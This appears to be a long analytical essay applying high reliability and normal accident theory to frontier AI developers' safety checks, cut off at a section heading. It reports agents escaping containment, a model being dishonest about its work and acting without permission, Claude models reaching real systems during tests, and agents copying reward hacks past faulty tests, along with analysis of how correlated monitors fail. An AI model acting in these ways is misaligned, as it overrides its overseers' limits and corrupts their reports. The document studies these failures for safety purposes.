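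Making checks independent is the least useful of these changes for deciding between the theories, because both sides expect it to improve detection. It could still count against high reliability theory if checkers unaware of each other's findings did much better than people who share an open channel, as carrier crews do. Removing a check is more informative, because if total harm falls after an organization removes a working safeguard, the safeguard was doing more harm than good.

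### A study that could decide

A decisive study would have to measure the harm a check causes as well as the errors it catches. *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration* is a practical model. Its researchers recruited on-duty nurses and midwives from four English hospital trusts, randomly assigned them to two groups, and watched each one prepare and give a simulated infusion. The participants faced the usual pressures and distractions of their wards, but no patient could be hurt.

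A study of redundancy could randomly assign hospital teams to work with no second check, with a second checker who sees the first result, or with a second checker who does not. Where a double-check is already standard, the first group would show the effect of removing it. Half the teams in each group would do simple tasks with time to pause. The rest would manage several infusions that affect one another and cannot safely stop, because Perrow's claim concerns complex and tightly coupled work. The study would then split these six groups into twelve by giving half the teams in each extra training, spare staff and clear authority to halt the task, since high reliability theorists attribute success to such conditions.

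The planted errors should include slips that one careful person could catch, such as a wrong vial. Others should come from a misleading source that both checkers read, such as a wrong weight in the patient's record. A third set should be orders that are each correct but dangerous together. Duplicate checkers would probably do well on the wrong vials and badly on the misleading records. The combined orders would test whether people notice problems that nobody is assigned to check for.

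In an experiment, two checkers would each record the errors they find before talking to each other, so that researchers could measure detection separately and jointly. Suppose people working alone find 70 percent of errors. Two independent people who worked as hard would find 1 − 0.3² = 91 percent between them. Suppose also that each finds only 60 percent when paired. They would then find 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent between them if their misses were independent, so social shirking has lowered detection by 7 points. If the pair finds 78 percent, shared mistakes have lowered it by another 6 points, but the pair still finds 8 points more than one person working alone.

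Researchers would need about 470 planted errors in each group to detect a gain of that size reliably, and more if results from the same person tend to be similar.

Observers would also count failures that the check causes. A second nurse might change a correct dose, interrupt a colleague at a bad moment, delay an urgent drug or leave another patient unwatched. Researchers should agree in advance how serious each kind of failure is, and where possible the people scoring the failures should not know which group a team was in.

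Even a low rate of such failures could cancel the benefit, because people check every dose but few doses contain an error. If one dose in 100 has an error, an 8-point gain in detection stops 80 errors in every 100,000 doses. A check that caused one equally serious failure in every 1,250 doses would cancel that gain. Observers who saw no such failure in 3,750 checked doses could use the 3/N rule to exclude a rate that high.

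Indirect harm is much harder to measure. If taking a second nurse away from other work to check doses raised errors in that work from 5 to 5.8 per 1,000 doses, researchers would need about 130,000 doses in each group to detect the increase reliably. A study that counts only the errors a check catches will therefore tend to favor redundancy, because its benefits are easier to detect than its harms.

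A short simulation would probably also underestimate shirking, because people who know they are in a study expect something to go wrong, as the guards in Bunn's mock attacks did. Part of the study would have to run on real wards for months. Researchers would plant harmless dummy errors rarely enough for staff to settle into their habits, with a pharmacist ready to intercept the errors. At one planted error per 500 doses, each group would need 235,000 doses to include 470 errors.

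The strongest evidence for Perrow and Sagan would be that adding a check raised total harm in complex, tightly coupled work, even for well-trained teams with spare staff, but not in simple work. Their case would be stronger still if many of the new failures were of kinds nobody had listed beforehand. High reliability theory would be best supported if the check lowered total harm in the complex, tightly coupled work, and if training and spare staff increased the benefit. Finding that two checkers beat one by less than the multiplication rule predicts would not settle the dispute, because both sides already expect it. In the laboratory monitoring experiments, pairs generally showed this smaller gain or did no better than one person.

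### Why catastrophes stay out of reach

Even a clear result on medicines would leave it uncertain whether redundancy helps prevent the worst accidents. Suppose one type of nuclear reactor has a major accident once in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers think an extra safety system would halve the rate. To confirm this reliably from accidents alone, they would need about 470,000 reactor-years with the system and as many without it. With 200 reactors in each group, that would take more than 2,000 years, during which nobody could change the designs.

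Researchers could count smaller failures instead of catastrophes, as they do with medication errors, but this works only if whatever reduces the smaller failures also reduces catastrophes. A safeguard may prevent many small failures and still contribute to a rare disaster. For example, counting routine faults would not have revealed the danger of the extra zirconium in the Fermi reactor.

Planted errors have a similar limit, because an experimenter can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, and Perrow worries most about combinations that nobody has imagined. Outsiders could partly address this by designing combinations that the system's own engineers do not know about. The experiment would then measure how often people cope with combinations that are new to them, which is close to what high reliability theorists claim their organizations do well. It still could not show how often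 a system will produce a combination that nobody has imagined.

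## Whether frontier AI developers resemble high reliability organizations

Frontier AI developers are too young for their accident record to show which theory fits them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) observes that none is much more than a decade old. Suppose a developer had released 30 major models without a catastrophe. By the 3/N rule, a catastrophe risk of about 10 percent per release would still be plausible, and the next model would differ from all 30. No developer can therefore pass a test like Roberts's, which requires an organization to have avoided catastrophe tens of thousands of times when it could have failed.

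One can still compare the developers with what each theory requires. The Berkeley researchers found certain conditions on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, and Perrow described the kind of system in which he thought such conditions would not be enough to prevent accidents. Because the Berkeley group studied no failures for comparison, its research does not show that a developer that met every condition would avoid a catastrophe.

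### Researchers who apply the theories to AI

Researchers applied both theories to AI before today's models existed. Maas (2018) drew on Perrow's normal accident theory in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*. Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high reliability organization.

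Barkett and colleagues start from the normalization of deviance, an idea from Vaughan's study of Challenger, in which an organization breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and people come to treat the breach as normal. In the histories of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, they find four mechanisms: pressure to produce, treating past success as proof of safety, a division of labor that keeps warnings from people who could act on them, and overseers who lose their independence. They argue that all four now operate together at the frontier developers, so a company could complete every safety test it has set itself and still drift toward disaster.

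All three of Barkett and colleagues' cases ended in disaster, so they have the weakness Perrow saw in accident investigations. The researchers accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they lead to failure.

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) build on Leveson's approach to safety. They criticize AI developers for trying to improve components, for example with a better-behaved model or an added filter, when accidents come from the whole system of people, incentives and technology. They recommend senior posts for safety staff, rewards for habitual skeptics, whom they call "curmudgeons", and honest self-examination after near misses. Most of this advice would be familiar to the Berkeley researchers, although Kroll and colleagues also cite Perrow with approval.

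Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, presents aviation and nuclear power as models for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. His subject is high-reliability engineering, which concerns proving that a design is safe, whereas high reliability theory concerns how people run it from day to day. He concedes that alignment researchers cannot adopt aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because they lack failure records, well-defined failures and systems that stay the same. This is a large concession, because Downer credits the safety of airliners to those three things.

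### Seven conditions

The table gives a judgment on each condition as of December 2026. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because they have disclosed the most.

| Condition | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the technology | Unmet |
| Stable procedures | Unmet in research, partly met in decisions about risk |
| Agreement that safety comes before output | Partly met |
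| Spare resources | Money met at Anthropic, staff time unknown |
| Feedback from errors | Partly met |
| Authority to stop | Met for one release at OpenAI, unknown for junior staff |
| Outside scrutiny | Partly met at four companies, unknown at others |

### Understanding and the volume of code

Carrier crews knew almost everything technical about their equipment. Developers know much less about their models, but they can measure a good deal of what the models do. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's tests showed that a new model was worse than its predecessor in two specific ways.

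These measurements are getting less informative as models improve. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in part of its August risk report because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered gains in ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with models already on the market.

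People also write little of the software. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). An engineer who wrote 100 lines in an eight-hour day had almost five minutes for each, but one who reviewed 4,500 lines in the same time would have about six seconds for each.

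Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's engineers as directing and reviewing the work instead of typing it. It warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that an earlier figure of eight times as much code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Lines of code are an equally rough guide to how much understanding people have lost, because an engineer can know what a program is for and how its parts fit together without reading every line. But some failures start with a small detail, such as the missing washer that caused the Truman to lose a jet.

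### The pace of change

The best evidence on how fast the work is changing comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team studied test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

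METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Improvement on less orderly work may not have sped up as much.

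Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for researchers. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Progress in a model's abilities comes partly from more computing power for training, growing at a rate c, and partly from better algorithms, improving at a rate a. If c stays the same and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

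2 + c/a.

The factor is 3 if computing power and algorithms had been contributing equally, and 2.5 if algorithms had been contributing twice as much as computing power. Cotra suggests the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain. Discovering better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor must grow by the square of the factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to very roughly ten times because new ideas are getting harder to find.

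Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speedup from AI at about twelve times. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) warned that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, which weakens the estimate as evidence. But even a fourfold speedup would give the people who check research far more to check, unless AI also did much of the checking.

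Rapid change also makes it hard to keep procedures stable. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports on the company's estimate of how much of its research and development Claude was leading. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, using ratings by its own models. New sailors on a carrier learn an established job from people who have done it many times, but at Anthropic the job changed substantially within six months, so experienced employees had to relearn it too.

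Procedures for judging risk are more settled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" in advance as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met this threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. A rule written beforehand therefore led to a public decision, although the policy in force dated only from July.

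### Safety, output and slack

La Porte and Consolini found leaders who prioritized both performance and safety, a looser standard than putting safety first. The heads of the leading AI developers say they want to move closer to this standard. The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders that September in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures.

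In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will not slow its research alone. He also finds a warning in the filing that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate the improvement of its own models. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, can space aircraft farther apart without losing flights to a rival control system with looser rules.

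Employees do not all agree on the goals either. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers at several developers who resigned and publicly complained that their employers were putting products ahead of safety. These resignations don't show what the remaining staff think, but they indicate less agreement than La Porte and Consolini described.

Anthropic has plenty of money. By Mowshowitz's count in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, though it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, about six times its cash. These figures don't show whether the people who review models and code have time to spare, which was the kind of slack that mattered on carriers. Kroll and colleagues list "permanent and relentless rush work" among the preconditions of disaster that are common in information technology. If safety teams work this way, more money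 will help only if managers use it to hire and train reviewers before they need them.

### Learning from errors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment environment. According to Barkett and colleagues, the agents combined several software vulnerabilities and broke into another company's working systems. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published an account of it, and METR, in a brief independent review, investigated how the agents had behaved and reasoned. The Navy, by contrast, kept no record of the arresting-gear mistakes that its crews corrected in time.

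Most errors in AI research are harder to notice than errors on an aircraft carrier. A crew that sets an arresting engine wrongly may find out within seconds, but a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently later. Navaie adds that an advanced model might hide unsafe behavior during an evaluation, so passing the test could itself be a bad sign. Checks by people who did not do the work are especially valuable when errors are this hard to see. Yet none of the ten alignment papers Navaie examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

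That sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks extends up to 28 percent. The sample also covers the research field but not the developers' internal work, where colleagues may repeat one another's tests without publishing the results. Nine of the ten papers substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, so the researchers were at least willing to say where they might be wrong.

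### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It canceled the release in late September because its own researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story published by CNA. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

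In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports why OpenAI cancelled the release. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when using them might be unsafe. Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

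The decision counts against the claim by Barkett and colleagues that people who urge caution must now prove their case. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely. The company accepted poor test results as sufficient reason for the decision, and its safety staff did not have to show that the model would cause a disaster.

OpenAI's decision shows that the company can stop a release after its researchers object. This resembles NASA's ordinary launch approval more than it resembles a carrier sailor's right to halt a landing alone. The decision does not show whether a junior researcher could have halted the release alone, or whether managers would have overruled the objection if the model had been more valuable. The July incident also shows that permission to stop is not enough, since nobody halted the agents before they broke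 into another company's systems.

OpenAI may have lost less by stopping than it would in other cases. It expected its next models to be more capable anyway, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A stricter test would involve a model far ahead of its rivals, with no replacement coming and evaluation results that were ambiguous instead of clearly worse. We also cannot infer from one correct refusal how often the company approves an unsafe model, because a wrong approval may go unnoticed for a long time.

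### Outside scrutiny

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually close access to models that the public cannot use. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR could test these models, read their written reasoning, and review unpublished evidence about the control of AI agents. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no control over its conclusions.

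METR has used this kind of access to criticize the companies that grant it. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

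Other people cannot check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR kept the right to say that this had happened. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together.

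The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report show why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just under two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions were defensible, but only the private one showed how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

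METR depends on the companies for its access. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who don't need the companies' permission, receive no money from them, and can publish what they find. Their model is the NTSB, which is independent of both the aviation regulator and the industry. Formal independence alone would not be enough, because evaluators can still be lenient, as the referees were when they made allowances for an undertrained carrier crew.

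Companies are hard to compare because those that disclose less give critics less to criticize. Anthropic looks worse than its rivals on the volume of AI-written code partly because it published the number. No published assessment of the other three companies is as deep as METR's assessment of Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check most of the seven conditions at a developer that has not let them in, and nobody should assume that it meets them.

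### AI development on Perrow's chart

Perrow's theory concerns the system itself, regardless of the habits of the people running it. Developers train models, use them internally, offer them to the public and sometimes publish their weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run and alter a model. These activities are similar in complexity but differ greatly in coupling.

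| Activity | Unforeseen interactions | Coupling | What a developer can do after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Many | Loose | Stop, or go back to an earlier version |
| Internal use | Many | Tightening | Shut the agents down, if someone notices in time |
| Hosted public use | Many | Moderate | Withdraw or restrict the model |
| Release of weights | Many | Very tight | Warn users, but not recall the copies |

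These placements are judgments, and critics could call them circular, a problem Perrow admitted in his own chart. Still, the case for complexity is fairly strong. Kroll and colleagues argue that a trained model packs a vast number of parts, inputs and human choices into what may look like one component. GPT-6.1 Astra improved at long tasks and writing while becoming less honest about its work, a combination that OpenAI presumably did not intend.

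Training is loosely coupled because the developer can save copies of a model along the way, pause, and repeat a stage that went wrong. Competition discourages delay, but the developer still has more time to respond than the operators of an overheating reactor. Perrow's theory therefore gives little reason to expect a system accident from training alone, as long as the model cannot act on the outside world during training.

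Internal use removes some of that room. Agents work faster than people can follow, and at Anthropic they write code and run experiments that shape later models. An error in a test could therefore affect the next model before anyone questions the test. The July incident resembles a system accident because several weaknesses combined to let the agents out. In Perrow's cases the failures coincide by bad luck, but OpenAI's agents linked the weaknesses through their own actions. A capable agent that tries many routes can find a combination that would almost never arise by chance, and Perrow's chart has no category for such a system.

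A company that hosts a model for the public can withdraw it, restore an older one or block a dangerous use, much as air traffic controllers can divert aircraft. This slack exists only if the company notices the problem and can withstand the consequences of acting. Withdrawal cannot undo what the model has already done, and it becomes harder as more customers build services on the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has almost no slack afterwards, because it cannot retrieve the copies, correct them or prevent people from removing their safeguards. Like a carrier crew before a jet catches the wire, it has to complete its checks in advance. Harm may still spread slowly enough for others to respond, for instance by repairing software that the model has learned to attack, so society as a whole is less tightly coupled to the mistake than the developer is.

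The same checks therefore work better for a hosted model than for one whose weights are published. Suppose that tests before release miss 10 percent of dangerous flaws, and that monitoring after release catches 60 percent of those in time for the developer to withdraw the model. With a hosted model, 4 percent of dangerous flaws get past both checks. With published weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model, so all 10 percent get through. To match the hosted model's protection, the developer would need tests that miss only 4 percent.

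## Whether AI developers' safety checks are independent

In the hosted-model example, monitoring caught 60 percent of the dangerous flaws that the tests had missed. A developer is more likely to know what share of all dangerous flaws its monitoring catches, and the two shares are equal only if tests and monitoring fail independently. Suppose the tests miss 10 percent of dangerous flaws, and monitoring catches 60 percent of all dangerous flaws but only 20 percent of those the tests miss. Then 8 percent escape both checks, twice the 4 percent that the developer would calculate by assuming independence.

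### The checks and their jobs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the checks the company used in the summer of 2026. The table groups the main ones and adds outside evaluation.

| Check | When it acts | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Before anyone uses the model | Make harmful behavior less likely |
| Alignment assessment | Before release | Look for harmful tendencies |
| Internal review | Before staff start using the model | Decide whether they may |
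| Sandboxing | During training, tests and internal use | Limit what the model can reach |
| Blocking classifiers | During use | Stop dangerous requests and answers |
| Offline monitoring | After the model has acted | Find misbehavior in its records |
| Code review | Before a software change takes effect | Catch faulty or harmful code |
| Outside evaluation | Before or after release | Test the company's evidence and conclusions |

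A classifier is a program that sorts text, here into safe and dangerous, and a sandbox is a closed computer environment.

Few of these checks are duplicates. The clearest exception is the pair of reviews that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, one by two of their colleagues and the other by METR. Training, classifiers and monitoring overlap because each can deal with a dangerous request, but they act at different moments. Sandboxing instead limits the damage if the others fail.

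In principle, checks with different jobs are better than several copies of one check, but they can still depend on the same setting, evidence or model.

### One setting, two safeguards

Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers find flagged conversations later, so the two were not independent layers of defense. In the beta-factor model, a shared cause like this limits safety, and adding more checks of the same kind cannot raise that limit.

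Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This makes serious misuse less likely, but it depends heavily on one model's judgment. Reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms, but any misuse that Claude overlooked would be among the unflagged ones, and The Next Web mentions no sample of those. Even if staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, under the 3/N rule misuse could still have occurred in up to one exchange per 1,000, or about 133,000 of the 133 million.

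Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms in its first risk report, in February 2026. It has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and it sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

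### Tests that switch off other safeguards

Some evaluations require a developer to remove a safeguard to see what the model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, so the models could reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluators deliberately gave a model internet access, and it took unauthorized actions there.

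These incidents support Perrow better than the contractor case does, because the evaluations helped to create the danger, while the missing classifiers only removed protection. OpenAI's agents also escaped during an evaluation. A second barrier around the test environment, run by different people, would address the problem more directly than abandoning such tests, since without them a developer would release models without knowing what they could do.

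### Shared evidence, deadlines and models

A model might behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, the company's own tests and an outsider's tests could both be wrong for the same reason. Monitoring ordinary use is less prone to this problem, as long as the model does not treat ordinary work as a test.

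Outside evaluators may also rely on the developer's evidence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release mainly from information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own, for which it had ten business days of access. If the benchmarks no longer register gains in ability, neither Anthropic nor METR can detect those gains from the scores.

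A release date puts time pressure on every check that has to finish before it. Two teams that would each find a flaw in a month may both miss it in a week. Adding a third team with the same deadline gives less protection than the multiplication rule for independent checks suggests, and giving the first two teams more time might help more.

Developers also have their models check one another. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractor transcripts, and it had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the August risk report. Mythos 5 had access to internal messages, documents and code, and it finished the review in 24 minutes. The Next Web reports three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two would have been worth addressing in greater detail if it had had more time, but it published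 the report anyway. A model can therefore find real faults in an assessment of its own model family, but its criticisms don't show what it missed.

### How alike the models' errors are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

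| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller, after allowing for other features. More accurate models also agreed more often, by about 13 points on the smaller leaderboard when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer that buys its checker from a rival may therefore gain less independence than it hopes, especially if both models are very accurate.

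This measure does not show how often two models are wrong on the same question, which the multiplication rule requires. It matters most when one model grades another by comparing the other's answers with its own. Suppose the grader is also wrong on half the questions that the other model gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those shared errors, the grader accepts 30 percent of the other model's errors. At the chance rate of one third, it would accept 17 percent. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as graders systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

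They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of résumés with job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of this agreement is probably correct, because a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but the result shows that similar models can give applicants few second chances.

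Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also allows for how accurate the models are. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. For example, two models that each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly should agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81.3 percent of them. If they agree on 90 percent, κ is 0.46. The full version also takes into account how confident each model is in its answers.

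Goel and colleagues had nine models grade, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. Models more similar to the grader tended to get higher grades, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate graders. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine graders. One grader, from the Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model correct on 71 percent of questions and a more capable Llama model correct on 67 percent.

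Both studies found that errors became more alike as models improved. The models they tested are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures are out of date. If the trend has continued, today's models are less independent than the figures suggest. Exam questions are also a limited guide to safety checks, because a model that cannot solve a problem may still recognize a dishonest solution.

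### Teams in which nobody owns safety

Copies of the same model can also behave differently in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, meeting the 95 percent target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would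 cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

The teams' programs usually caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models; 35 or 36 points with two others; and between 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

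Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried each version with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, but no version closed the gap.

In the most effective remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Appointing a safety lead without the document raised it by 26 points, slightly more than the 24 points gained by using a single agent instead of a team. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole result worked better than asking several agents to check parts of it.

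Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Differences in those three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers did not randomly assign agents to test or fix anything, and because another Claude model read the transcripts with access to each run's outcome.

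The second programming job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker support. Mythos Preview's gap there was 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

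### Cheating that spreads

Diffusion of responsibility makes each agent less careful. Agents can also learn bad behavior from one another, which makes their failures even less independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of which ran on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions required agents to report a faulty test and forbade writing code just to pass it.

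When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' work, which labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

The multiplication rule can fail badly at these rates. If three agents each cheated independently 7 percent of the time, all three would cheat about three times in 10,000. If the first cheats at that rate and the other two see an accepted cheat, all three cheat about six times in 100, roughly 180 times as often.

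In one experiment, an AI reviewer decided which work to accept from agents running on the same model. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so sharing a model did not stop it from recognizing misconduct. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, which spread the behavior. Of the 172 agents who saw them, 59 went on to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

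The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. The experiments covered only one kind of programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

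### What carries over to human reviewers

People also check less when they share a task, as the chemical-plant experiments found, but their reasons may differ from those of AI agents. A busy person saves effort by relying on a colleague. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that AI agents stay within their assigned tasks because developers train them to follow instructions closely. Making one person responsible for the whole result could help human teams too, since individual feedback removed loafing in Cymek's experiments. The size of the effect among agents can't be used to estimate its size among people.

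The accepted cheats Vaid describes resemble the normalization of deviance at NASA, but NASA's managers took years to get used to damaged O-rings, while the agents copied the cheat after seeing one example. They may have done so partly because the example showed them a method that worked, not only because the group seemed to approve.

Developers can restore independence among agents in ways that are impossible with people, such as replacing an agent with a fresh one that lacks its memory. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Developers can also automatically hide earlier verdicts from every AI checker, whereas nurses rarely manage fully independent double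 checks.

### What second checkers have caught

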